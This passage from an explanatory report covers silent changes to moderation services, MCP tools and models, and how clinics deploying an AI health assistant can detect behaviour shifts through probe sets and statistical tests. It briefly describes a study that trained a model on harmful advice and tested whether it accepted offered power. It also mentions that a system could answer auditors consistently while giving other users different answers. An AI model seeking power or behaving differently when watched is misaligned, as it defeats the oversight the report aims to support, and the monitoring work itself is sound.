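An and colleagues point out that collections that keep changing, such as news articles, need their own safety strategies. To find out how much ordinary changes matter, researchers would need dated snapshots of the documents read by one system that real people use. They could save the clinics' whole corpus every week for a year, then run the assistant on each copy. They would have to keep the model version, instructions, search settings, temperature, tool responses and moderation service fixed so that only the documents differed.

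The questions should include contested ones, such as whether acetaminophen is safe in pregnancy, along with questions about doses, requests the assistant should refuse, and harmless questions for comparison. The assistant would answer each question several times per snapshot because of the random variation that Ning measured. With 52 snapshots, 300 questions and five answers to each, this would produce 78,000 answers to compare. Judges who didn't know the dates would decide whether the recommendation had changed, because a similarity score can't establish that.

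When an answer changed, the researchers could put the old version of one page back into the new corpus and see whether the old answer returned. They could also run the same snapshots with a different instruction about how to use the documents, which would help separate the mechanisms. If the answers changed only when a page gained or lost a relevant fact, the clinics could limit their checks to edits of that kind. If small, harmless edits also changed what the assistant refused, the clinics would have to test the whole system after every update. Outsiders could not run this experiment on their own, because a commercial deployer can change its model or instructions without telling them.

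## How often moderation services and tools change without notice

That experiment would keep the moderation service and the tools fixed, but in ordinary use they change too. How closely the clinics should watch them depends partly on whether the changes are visible. If the maker of the drug-label tool attaches a version number to every reply, clinics have little excuse for ignoring it. It is harder to blame them for first learning of a change from a patient if a moderation service installed a new classifier at the same web address without telling anyone.

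Nobody has counted quiet changes across all suppliers. There is good evidence about one moderation service, though, and there are rougher counts for tools.

### Google's Perspective API

Perspective API is a free service that scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, roughly rudeness that would drive people out of a discussion. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. The review found 241 research papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to grade or flag text in tests of language models, and 29 used it to filter the models' training text.

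RealToxicityPrompts, published in 2020, is a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web with their toxicity scores from Perspective. Each sentence is split into an opening, for a language model to continue, and the rest. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of openings scoring above 0.5, the study's cutoff for toxic text, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49 percent drop, but these counts give 46 percent. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

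Many of the new scores were better. The score for an opening about Semen Padang Football Club, an Indonesian team, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, presumably because the old classifier had treated the club's name as English. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Most of the largest increases were for openings with obscenities or slurs. But the words "black", "white" and "sex" were common in the openings that stopped counting as toxic, so the update also affected how people could talk about race and sex on any site that relied on the scores.

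Google had a mailing list for announcing such updates, but it told members that it could not notify them of every new model and that scores might change unannounced. Users couldn't request an earlier version. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of a method that other researchers had published only a few months before for making language models less toxic. Its average worst-case score (the highest among 25 replies to the same opening) had already dropped from 33.2 to 23.6 percent. They found no announcement that would explain the change.

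The updates also altered a public ranking. HELM, a benchmark run by Stanford researchers, used Perspective to measure how often 37 language models wrote toxic text. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored text in April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old. Thirteen models got a different result, which led to 24 changes of rank because each model that moves displaces others. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, where first is the least toxic, although its text was the same.

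Most of these differences were small, and the models at the top of the ranking barely moved, so a deployer looking for one of the least toxic models would have had much the same shortlist. But a deployer choosing between two models in the middle could have picked the wrong one because HELM had scored them with different versions of the classifier.

### What a fixed threshold does when the scores move

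Some websites block text at a fixed threshold, as the clinics do. Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for software that runs comment sections, by default rejects any comment that scores above 0.8 on Perspective. At that setting, a site would have rejected the sentence about the Indonesian football club in 2020 but published it in 2023. It would have done the reverse with another opening, which contained a misspelled obscenity and whose score rose from 0.21 in 2020 to 0.91 in 2023.

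The collection originally had 25,000 whole sentences in each quarter of the scale, so a threshold of 0.75 would have blocked 25,000 of them in 2020 and 5,228 in 2023.

The study's percentages don't apply to a typical website's comment section, where the shift was probably much smaller. Very high scores are rare in everyday text, so a sample chosen for its high scores will include many sentences that the old classifier had scored too high, and almost any new version would score those lower.

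The same add-on skips the toxicity check if Perspective takes longer than 300 milliseconds to respond. A slowdown at Google could therefore let through comments the site would normally reject, even if the classifier has not changed.

### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It stopped taking requests from new users in February 2026 and is not offering direct help with moving to another service. Jigsaw announced the closure many months ahead, so this is not a quiet change, but every site that still uses Perspective has to replace it or do without.

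Sites that replace Perspective can't simply keep their thresholds, because a score of 0.8 will mean something different on another company's scale. Even on Perspective, it never meant that 80 percent of comments with that score were toxic, because according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores as if half of all text were toxic, which is not true of any real comment section.

The closure also makes past decisions harder to examine. Suppose a user asks in 2027 why a newspaper's website rejected her comment in 2021. If the newspaper kept the score, it can tell her the score, but neither of them can rerun the comment through Perspective to see whether a later version would have accepted it. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 research datasets, which will help researchers but not this user. They have also asked Jigsaw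 to release the old models.

They doubt that OpenAI's moderation service is a good successor, partly because it offers "a single omni-moderation-latest alias" behind which the model may change. The alias is not the only option, because OpenAI's model page, *omni-moderation*, also lists the September 2024 version, which deployers can pin. However, the sample code in OpenAI's programming guide uses the "latest" alias, so anyone who copies it will be switched to whatever model OpenAI installs next.

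Notice can also give too little detail to be useful. In *Minor ML Update*, Merchia (2026) told customers of Moveworks, which sells AI assistants for workplaces, that the company had improved its toxicity filter and made moderation "more reliable and consistent". Moveworks had released the new filter between April 20 and 24, but the post is dated April 30, and a link to the specific improvements followed on May 27. Unless Moveworks also told customers some other way, some had been using the new filter for ten days before they heard of it, and for five weeks before they could find out what had changed.

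### A census of tools

AI systems that use the Model Context Protocol get their tools from programs called "servers". *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined a full copy of a public registry of these servers, collected in August 2026, when it listed 21,643. Kraishan compared successive versions of the entries for the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, and found that 51.1 percent of these servers had changed their description, their software packages or the web address where they run.

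For 40.6 percent of the servers, at least one change was silent, which Kraishan defines as a change to the server's description or destination while its identifiers stayed the same. The old and new entries are both public, so anyone who compared them would see the difference, but the protocol doesn't alert people who installed the server earlier. Many of the changes are trivial. Kraishan counted any rewritten description as silent, even if the rewrite only corrected a spelling mistake, and 36.4 percent of the servers had a rewritten description.

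A move to a different host is more serious. This happened with 370 servers (4.2 percent), which kept their registry names but sent requests to a different internet domain or machine. If the clinics' drug-label tool did this, questions about patients' medicines might start going to a company the clinics had never heard of. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were "surely routine migrations", such as a change of web-hosting company, but he is concerned that neither the registry nor the software that uses the tool can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

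The percentages leave out 12,743 servers that had published only one version. If those are included, about 21 percent of the registry changed. But a server that runs on its maker's own computers can change without a new registry entry, so some of the 12,743 may have changed as well. The typical server is also obscure, with one star (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, so the tools that hospitals and banks use may be more stable. At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day of their first release, probably because their makers were correcting early mistakes.

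The registry also omits tool definitions, the information a deployer would most want. A definition is the text that describes to a model what a tool does and which inputs it accepts, and none of the registry's 72,606 version records contains one. The maker of the drug-label tool could rewrite its definition, or change which label the tool returns by default, and the registry entry could stay the same.

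In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared tool definitions across 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the servers' original tools and removed another 22.1 percent. Rewritten descriptions and added tools were among the most common changes.

They also tested servers hosted by third parties once a week for twelve weeks, and the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent. A server that has stopped working usually returns an error, which a deployer should notice unless the deployer's software treats a missing reply as a real result, as in the earlier drug-interaction example.

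Liu and colleagues tested whether updates affect what AI systems do. They had a language model write realistic updates for 123 servers, because many real old versions no longer ran, then gave twelve models 201 tasks with the original and the updated tools. GPT-5.4 did 13.7 percent worse after the updates and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 14.4 percent worse. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. The results show that a tool update can change an AI system's behavior, but they are weak evidence of how updates affect behavior on contested subjects or safety, because a typical task was to look up trains from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a travel plan.

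### A repository that becomes public

GitHub offers an MCP server with a tool that creates a repository, which is a store for a project's files. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, sent the same request to two versions of this server. The request gave the new repository a name and left out the optional "private" setting. Version 1.3 treated the omission as a request for a public repository, and version 1.4 treated it as a request for a private one. (Kim and Kang intercepted the requests, so they didn't create any real repositories.)

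The newer default is safer, but a request written for version 1.4 can be dangerous if version 1.3 carries it out. Suppose a programmer at the clinics asks an AI assistant to store a set of test questions, some of them copied from real patients. The assistant reads version 1.4's definition, which makes repositories private by default, so it correctly leaves the privacy setting out of its request. While the software waits for the programmer's approval, the company that runs the server finds a fault in version 1.4 and goes back to version 1.3. The programmer then approves the unchanged request, and the patients' questions go into a public repository because version 1.3 makes repositories public by default.

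Kim and Kang reproduced this by running two copies of each version side by side, as companies often do during an update. Requests written for version 1.4 asked for a public repository whenever they happened to reach an older copy. In another test, they gave an OpenAI model an invented tool and changed the tool's default recipient while each request was waiting for permission. All 12 delayed requests went to the new recipient.

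Advance notice would not have helped the programmer, because the assistant had the correct definition when it wrote the request. An ordinary tool request contains the tool's name and inputs but doesn't identify the version the model wrote it for. The simplest protection is to state every important setting. When Kim and Kang included an explicit instruction to make the repository private, both versions followed it. But a deployer can do this only for settings it has thought of, and some may be added after it writes its instructions.

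In two other tools, the behavior changed while the relevant definition stayed the same. One version of DBHub, a database tool, altered a database even though the tool was supposed to be in read-only mode, and a later version refused the same request. The later version fixed a fault, but a deployer that compared the two definitions would have found no difference.

### Whether the software asks for approval again

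People often have to approve a tool before an AI system may use it, and they might expect the software to ask again if the tool later becomes more powerful. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) checked how eight products handled such changes at the end of September 2026. The products included programming kits, applications such as Claude Code and VS Code, and a security scanner. They ran four of the products against a test server that changed a file-reading tool partway through a session. The tool kept its name and description, but it lost a restriction on which files it could read and gained a setting for sending data to a web address. For the other four products, they read the code or the documentation.

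They could determine the behavior of six products, and none of the six asked for approval again. One of them, the Vercel AI SDK, can report that a tool has changed if the programmer turns on that option. The scanner used to compare tools' descriptions, which would have missed this change, and its makers later removed that check. The documentation for the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, doesn't explain what happens when a tool changes.

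Ameur and colleagues then looked for changes of this sort in 604 releases of 39 real server packages. They found 1,197 changes to a tool's inputs between releases. In 580 of these, every old request still worked, so a deployer would have no particular reason to look. But 412 of the 580 let the tool accept new input, and in at least 76 the new input affected what the tool acted on, where it sent data or how it ran. For example, Desktop Commander, a tool that runs commands on a user's computer, began to let the AI system choose the command interpreter, and a safety rule written for one interpreter may not work for another.

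These 76 cases show that such changes happen, but they don't establish how common they are, because the sample was not random and most of the cases came from a handful of servers. The study also covers only changes visible in a tool's list of inputs. If the maker of the drug-label tool changed the default on its own computers, the list would stay the same and the study's method would not detect the change.

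The makers of this software have a reason not to ask for approval every time. In the releases studied, requiring new approval after any change to a tool's definition would have produced 2,004 requests. Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when a tool might accept something it did not accept before, which would have cut the number to 645. They concede that even this many could lead people to click "approve" without reading. The clinics would then have records of consent to changes that no one had considered.

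### How many of the changes matter

Most of the changes in these studies are harmless. Makers of tools correct descriptions, add ways to sort results and move to cheaper computers. Ameur and colleagues examined 1,197 changed tools and confirmed that the changes affected the tool's powers in 76 of them, about 6 percent. A change to a tool's powers may not change what a system tells people about abortion or overdoses, and none of the tool studies tested whether it did. The Perspective study comes closest, because a toxicity score can directly decide what a website publishes, but it measured only scores and not any site's decisions.

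The counts also leave out changes that could matter more. They cover software and its definitions, but manufacturers can rewrite the labels in a drug-label feed for years while the feed's definition stays the same. None of the counts would have included the renamed column in the Veterans Affairs dataset. An estimate of values-relevant quiet changes based on these counts could therefore be far too high or far too low.

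Clinics can read about some changes but have to detect others themselves. Software can compare a tool's definition with yesterday's copy at almost no cost, so it seems fair to expect even a small clinic to do this and to use a dated version of a classifier where the supplier offers one. But a supplier may replace the classifier behind an unchanged address without documenting it, so it would be unreasonable to expect the clinic to learn of the change by reading. The clinic would have to send the service the same texts at regular intervals and compare the scores, which is how Pozzobon and colleagues found that Perspective had changed.

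## How monitoring can detect a change in behavior

A clinic that regularly sends its moderation service the same texts is checking only one component. Patients see the answer that all the components produce together, so the clinic also has to test the whole assistant. The usual method is a probe set, a fixed list of questions asked repeatedly. It is useful only if the clinic can tell a real change from the assistant's normal variation.

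### Building a probe set

The clinics could use the same mix as the experiment with weekly snapshots: contested questions, questions about doses, requests that the assistant should refuse, and harmless questions for comparison. They should also note which answers ought to stay the same whatever is in the news. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas et al., 2025) separated its questions this way. News during the campaign could reasonably change the answer to "How will [state] vote?", but it was unlikely to explain a change in a description of the healthcare debate before 2024.

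The probes should also vary who is asking. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their political views before asking a question. On abortion, Grok 3 adapted its position to both liberal and conservative users, while the later Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. The average position stayed flat, so an audit that tracked only the average would have missed the change. The clinics could write some probes from the perspective of a nervous first-time mother and others from that of a nurse.

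They would then ask the assistant each question in a new conversation, with the settings that patients get, because a change in behavior can be large under one setting and barely visible under another. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained one copy of a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and another copy only on good advice. The test questions offered the model extra resources or power, which it was supposed to decline. When the copies reasoned before answering, they gave nearly the same share of acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, the share was 30 percentage points lower for the copy trained on harmful advice.

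Each answer gets four scores:

- **Stance:** how far the answer reassures the patient or warns her, on a fixed scale.
- **Hedging:** whether it avoids a clear recommendation, for example by calling the evidence mixed.
- **Refusal:** whether it declines to answer.
- **Cited sources:** which pages it names.

Stance and refusal need separate scores because audits often record a refusal as the midpoint of the scale. Timoneda points out that an average of 5 out of 10 could then come from a system that refuses everyone, one that always gives a balanced answer, or one that tells each side what it wants to hear.

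The clinics can have a person or a second language model score the answers, or use a list to count hedging words. They must use the same scorer throughout and keep the original answers, because an updated scorer could make behavior appear to change when it hadn't, as Perspective's updates did. With the same scorer, most of its biases cancel out when the clinics compare two periods. In Kaplan's tests, the scoring model accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the noise and the tested models for most of the rest, so adding questions was more useful than finding a better scorer.

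### Ordinary variation and the permutation test

Before looking for changes, the clinics should run the probe set several times while, as far as they know, nothing has changed. Kaplan calls this a null test. It shows how much the scores vary by chance.

Suppose that the assistant hedged in 4, 5, 5, 6 and 5 percent of its answers on five days, and in 9, 10, 11, 9 and 11 percent on the next five. The average rose from 5 to 10 percent. A permutation test asks how often a gap this large would appear if the dates made no difference. It puts all ten daily figures together, divides them into two groups of five in every possible way, and calculates the gap between the averages each time. The p-value is the share of these divisions with a gap at least as large as the real one:

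*p* = (number of divisions with a gap of at least *D*) ÷ (total number of divisions)

Here *D* is the real gap of 5 points, in either direction. There are 252 ways to divide ten days into two groups of five. Only two of them, the real division and the same one with the groups swapped, produce a gap of 5 points, so *p* = 2/252, or about 0.008. Analysts often treat a p-value below 0.05 as a sign of a real change. With more data, there are too many divisions to try them all, so software tries a few thousand at random.

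The example uses daily averages because answers from one day may share a cause, such as a temporary fault. The test also assumes that, without a change, any day's average could just as easily have come from any other day. A slow drift breaks this assumption and can make an ordinary trend look like a sudden change.

### How many answers a test needs

The clinics also need to know how small a change they could detect. Suppose they want to notice if the share of hedged answers doubles from 5 to 10 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the 5 percent level) and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of this size (80 percent power). The number of answers they need in each period is roughly:

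*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The term in square brackets is the chance variation in yes-or-no results, and the last term is the size of the change, squared. A slightly more exact formula gives 435. Smaller changes take many more answers to detect. A rise from 5 to 20 percent takes only about 76 answers in each period, while a rise from 5 to 6 percent takes more than 8,000. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each of two models to distinguish misbehavior rates of 0.4 and 0.9 percent, though published studies might report such a difference from far fewer.

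The 435 answers have to be independent. If the clinics care about only one question, they can ask it 435 times in new conversations, provided that they spread the repeats over several days. If they want to know whether the assistant has become more hesitant about medicines in pregnancy generally, they could also get 435 answers by asking 29 questions 15 times each, but those answers may not be independent. When the agency rewrites a page that only one of the questions depends on, all 15 answers to that question may change together, and the clinics have then learned about only one question.

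Kaplan measured this effect with six wordings of each question. Answers to the same question were so similar that the variance of a comparison rose by a factor of up to three. At that upper limit, the clinics would need about 1,300 answers instead of 435. The remedy is to use many different questions, compare each with its own earlier answers, and treat all the answers to a question as one unit in the test.

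### False alarms on forty topics

If the clinics test 40 topics every week at the 5 percent level, they should expect about two false alarms a week (40 × 0.05) even if nothing has changed. In one of Kaplan's null tests, 2 of 40 comparisons between two samples from the same model appeared to show a difference, which is exactly this rate.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. A topic then raises an alarm only if *p* < 0.05/40, or 0.00125, which limits the chance of any false alarm in a given week to 5 percent. But this makes the test less sensitive, so to detect the same rise from 5 to 10 percent with 80 percent power, the clinics would need about 920 answers per topic in each period instead of 435, or nearly 37,000 a week for all 40 topics.

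It would take less testing to keep the 5 percent level for a first test and repeat the test only on the topics that raise an alarm. About one false alarm in twenty would survive the second test, leaving around five a year. The second test needs new answers for the current week and a separate set of stored answers from the earlier period, because reusing an unusual earlier sample could cause the same false alarm twice.

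A change may also affect many topics, but each too slightly to detect on its own. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses Fisher's method for such cases, which combines the separate p-values by adding their logarithms and multiplying the total by −2. If all 40 topics had a p-value of 0.2, none would be notable alone, but the combined p-value would be below 0.001. The method assumes that the tests are independent, but the clinics' topics share a model and often the same pages, so the combined result would overstate the evidence for a change.

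### Three changes in one month

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) describes the use of a probe set on chatbots as the public would see them. The five configurations were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Twice a day for 30 days, from September 13 to October 12, 2026, Vasilyev asked each to judge the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms. The chatbots gave a score, a confidence rating and a short comment for each item, for a total of 16,500 judgments.

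Most judgments were stable. Scores for presidential actions ranged from −5 to +5, and two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. The difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger between runs on different days, probably because Vasilyev changed the order of the items every day. A probe set sent as one long list should therefore use the same orders in both periods.

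Vasilyev also found three service changes that left little or no visible trace. The clearest was in Mistral's chatbot on September 27. The table compares the 14 days before with the 16 days after.

| Mistral's answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length of comments on presidential actions (characters) | 30.8 | 89.5 |
| Length of comments on reforms (characters) | 22.6 | 86.5 |
| Average size of scores for actions, ignoring plus or minus | 3.20 | 2.50 |
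| Confidence about actions (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Average score for reforms (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.16 |
| Confidence about reforms (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 2.72 |
| Difference between two runs on the same day (actions) | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Distance from the other chatbots' average score (actions) | 0.85 | 0.51 |

Permutation tests on the daily figures gave p-values below 0.01 for all eight measures. For five of them, the ranges of daily figures before and after the change did not overlap. A user would mainly have noticed that the "incognito" mode had been renamed "Temporary chat" and, a day later, that a separate "Think" option had disappeared. Mistral said in its release notes that it was moving accounts to a new version of the product in stages, but it doesn't state in its documentation which model the new version uses.

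On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the end of its training data instead of January. Its comments were also about 16 percent longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested. Vasilyev suspects that a different model or configuration was running under the same name.

The change in Claude Opus 5 resembled the clinics' hedging example. On five days between September 15 and 21, the share of its comments with words such as "uncertain" or "contested" rose to 12.5 percent at both effort settings, from 6.2 percent on the other days before September 22. It also scored many more actions as zero. On September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Opus 5 went back to its usual answers, and Vasilyev doesn't know why. Vasilyev picked the five days after looking at the results, so the contrast looks sharper than it would in a planned test. A fairer comparison of all the days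 before September 22 with all the days after still found significant differences in 11 of 12 measures.

The study shows that a modest probe set can detect changes in contested judgments, including changes that last only a few days. It does not show that a third-party source caused any of them. The Mistral shift coincided with a change to the company's own product. The chatbots could search the web, but a user has no record of the model version, standing instructions or tools behind an answer.

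### Longer audits of political answers

Researchers have called for continuous monitoring since at least 2023, when *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Cen and colleagues followed twelve models almost daily from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They asked 573 questions in 22 ways each, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front, for a total of more than 12,000 prompts. The study cost about $33,500, plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google.

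To compare many kinds of answer, Cen and colleagues converted each into a vector, as Salari and colleagues did, and measured its distance from that question's average over the whole period. Some models drifted, and several changed suddenly. GPT-4o's answers shifted on October 2, when OpenAI moved the name "gpt-4o" to a newer version. Several Claude and GPT models had also shifted on September 3, but the researchers found no update that would explain it. Because these models come from rival companies, the researchers' own software could also be the cause. The changes were mild. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still declined to predict how people at different income levels would vote but began to mention historical trends.

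Cen and colleagues ran some models both with and without web search, which comes closer to testing the influence of outside sources. Around October 11, GPT-4o's answers changed with search but not without it, as one would expect if the search results had changed. But the researchers had limited the length of answers to save money, and around then more of the answers with search were cut off. They think this could explain the shift. A monitor should therefore record incomplete answers separately, or it may mistake them for a change in the views the model expresses.

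*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues, 2026) is a longer study of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that used political questions based on real changes in regulation. According to Vasilyev's summary, the answers to weekly questions drifted slightly to the right over 36 weeks, often when a new model was released, and became more hedged. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) also found newer GPT versions less left-leaning, across 4,000 answers. New models probably caused the changes in both studies, so neither study shows how often a changed data source has the same effect.

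### Cheap checks on the model

Checking only whether the model has changed costs far less. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities, along with the text. These contain much more information than the chosen token. If the probability of "Hello" falls from 60 to 55 percent, the model will usually still write "Hello", but the log probability will show the drop.

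*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes in a model by sending it the single letter "x" and requesting one token in reply, along with log probabilities. These vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process several users' requests together. The method therefore collects several replies from each period, averages each token's log probability, and measures how much the averages have changed. A permutation test then determines whether the change is larger than chance would explain. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training.

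One study checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is an address where a company runs a particular model for customers. The study found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks with its method would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

The companies have not confirmed the 37 suspected changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. The count is probably conservative, since the monitoring software reported a change only when the movement was at least twelve standard deviations above its recent average. But an alarm may reflect only different hardware or software, which the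 method can't distinguish from a new model.

Monitoring also depends on companies' cooperation. Only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token checks there.

A later method, B3IT, needs only the text of the reply. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses "border inputs", which are prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature a model should always choose the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny variations in the calculation can change which one it chooses. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives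 the same first token every time.

To find border inputs, they send many short prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They then send five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and later send each three more times to check for changes. If two tokens are equally likely, three replies will agree by chance a quarter of the time. The chance of this for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, so 15 one-token replies can be strong evidence of a change.

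Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, a switch from one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, they found usable border inputs for 78 percent.

The clinics could use the same idea for their moderation service. A draft that scores 0.02 will probably pass under any new classifier, but one that scores 0.39 is just below the clinics' threshold of 0.40, so a small change in scoring may block it. Stored drafts that score near the threshold would therefore reveal a change sooner than randomly selected ones.

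### What a one-letter prompt can't detect

A one-letter check would not detect the change to the agency's page. The letter "x" goes directly to the model, without any retrieved documents. Neither the model's weights nor its input has changed, so its log probabilities stay within their usual range, even though the assistant may be giving every pregnant patient a new warning. Sending "x" through the whole assistant wouldn't help either, because the letter wouldn't lead the retrieval software to return a page about acetaminophen. B3IT has the same limitation if its border inputs are unrelated to the page.

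Topic probes can detect the new warning because they make the assistant retrieve the page and use it. But they are poor at detecting small model updates, because an update may affect topics that aren't on the list. They also take much more computation than a one-letter check. Testing 40 topics with 435 answers each takes 17,400 full answers a week, while a one-letter check uses one token an hour.

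The clinics therefore need both. They could run a model check every hour, compare each important page with its stored copy every day, and run the topic probes on the assistant every week. If either of the first two checks raised an alarm, the clinics would have reason to run the relevant probes immediately. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking as a first warning of this kind, leading to a closer investigation. If the topic probes show a shift but the model check doesn't, the model is less likely to be the cause, though the clinics would still have to find out what is.

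### Who should do the monitoring

The clinics, as deployers, are best placed to run the daily checks because they can test the assistant exactly as patients use it, with the real corpus, tools and thresholds. They can record which page the software retrieved for each probe and suspend the assistant's advice on a topic within minutes. They can also run the probes on a new version of a page before the assistant uses it, to catch bad answers before patients see them. But a two-doctor clinic can't pay for thousands of probes a week. Small clinics could share the cost if the company that sells them the assistant ran one probe set for all its customers, but this would test only what their systems have in common.

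An outside auditor, such as a university or a consumer group, usually sees only the final answers, but it is independent and can compare many systems. It can put the same question to fifty health assistants, and if thirty of them change their answers on the same day, it can look for a supplier they share. No single clinic could notice this pattern. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls for outside organizations to question chatbots on many subjects every day or week, because researchers usually can't find out afterward what a chatbot was telling people before an election.

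Auditors face practical obstacles. Cen and colleagues left consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT out of their study because most limited the number of questions, and because a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations could let one day's questions affect the next day's answers. The researchers would have needed new accounts every day. A company that recognized an auditor's questions could also give the auditor consistent answers while other users got different ones, although it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

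A regulator can demand dated logs, retrieved pages and an explanation from the people responsible, which an auditor can't get. It probably can't question every clinic's assistant each week, but it could require deployers of safety-critical assistants to run a probe set and keep the results, then repeat some of the probes itself without notice. It should keep some of its own probes secret so that deployers can't prepare for all of them.

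### The harm done before an alarm

Monitoring detects a change only after the assistant has started to give different answers. Chauvin and colleagues report that in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure worsened Claude's responses for weeks before anyone identified them. At their peak, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to one model.

Suppose 60 pregnant patients a day ask the clinics' assistant about acetaminophen, and the clinics run all their probes on Sunday night. If the agency rewrites its page early on Monday, about 420 patients will get the new answer before the next test. If the change only doubles the rate of hedging from 5 to 10 percent, the test has a one-in-five chance of missing it, and the clinics won't test again for another week.

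The clinics could detect large changes sooner by spreading the 435 probes over the week, about 62 a day, without running more of them. A small rise in hedging would still take a week to detect. But a rewritten page can change a large share of the answers at once. If hedging jumped from 5 to 50 percent, about twenty answers from before the change and twenty from after it would usually be enough to detect it, so the clinics would know within a day. Daily testing creates more opportunities for false alarms, so the clinics would have to set a stricter threshold for each test.

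For some answers, the clinics shouldn't wait for a statistical test. A single answer giving a maximum dose above the one their pharmacist approved is enough reason to stop the assistant. Software can compare every stated dose with the approved figure before the patient sees it, in real conversations as well as in probes. No such rule exists for a contested question, such as a possible link with autism, and the clinics may need dozens or hundreds of answers to be sure the advice has changed. By then some patients will have acted on the new advice, and the clinics can contact them only if they have kept dated records of what the assistant told each patient.

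## How to find out which supplier caused a change

One Monday, the clinics' probes trigger an alarm because 24 percent of the assistant's answers about pain medicines are unsafe, up from 2 percent four weeks earlier. Some answers, for example, give too high a dose. During those four weeks, the public health agency rewrote its page on acetaminophen and the moderation service installed a new classifier. The clinics have to find out whether one, both or neither of these changes caused the increase.

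The component that seems responsible for a change may not have caused it. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) observes that developers may blame the model when an outside tool has failed, and investigate the tool when the model has called it incorrectly. Asking a language model to find the cause in the logs is also unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best language model judge found the step that caused a failure only about 14 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a log alone can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened at the same time. To identify the cause, the clinics have to rerun the assistant with one thing changed, which requires good records.

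### What to record

| Part of the system | What to record for each answer | Can the clinics restore the old version? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved pages | The exact passages, with address, date, hash and similarity scores | Yes, from stored copies |
| Drug-label tool | The full request and response, the time and any version number | Partly, by reusing stored responses |
| Model | The dated version name, temperature and other settings | Only while the developer offers it |
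| Clinics' instructions | The full system prompt and its version | Yes |
| Moderation service | The draft, its scores, the threshold and the classifier's version | Only while the supplier runs it |

A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a different one, so the clinics can check whether a page has changed by comparing its old and new hashes.

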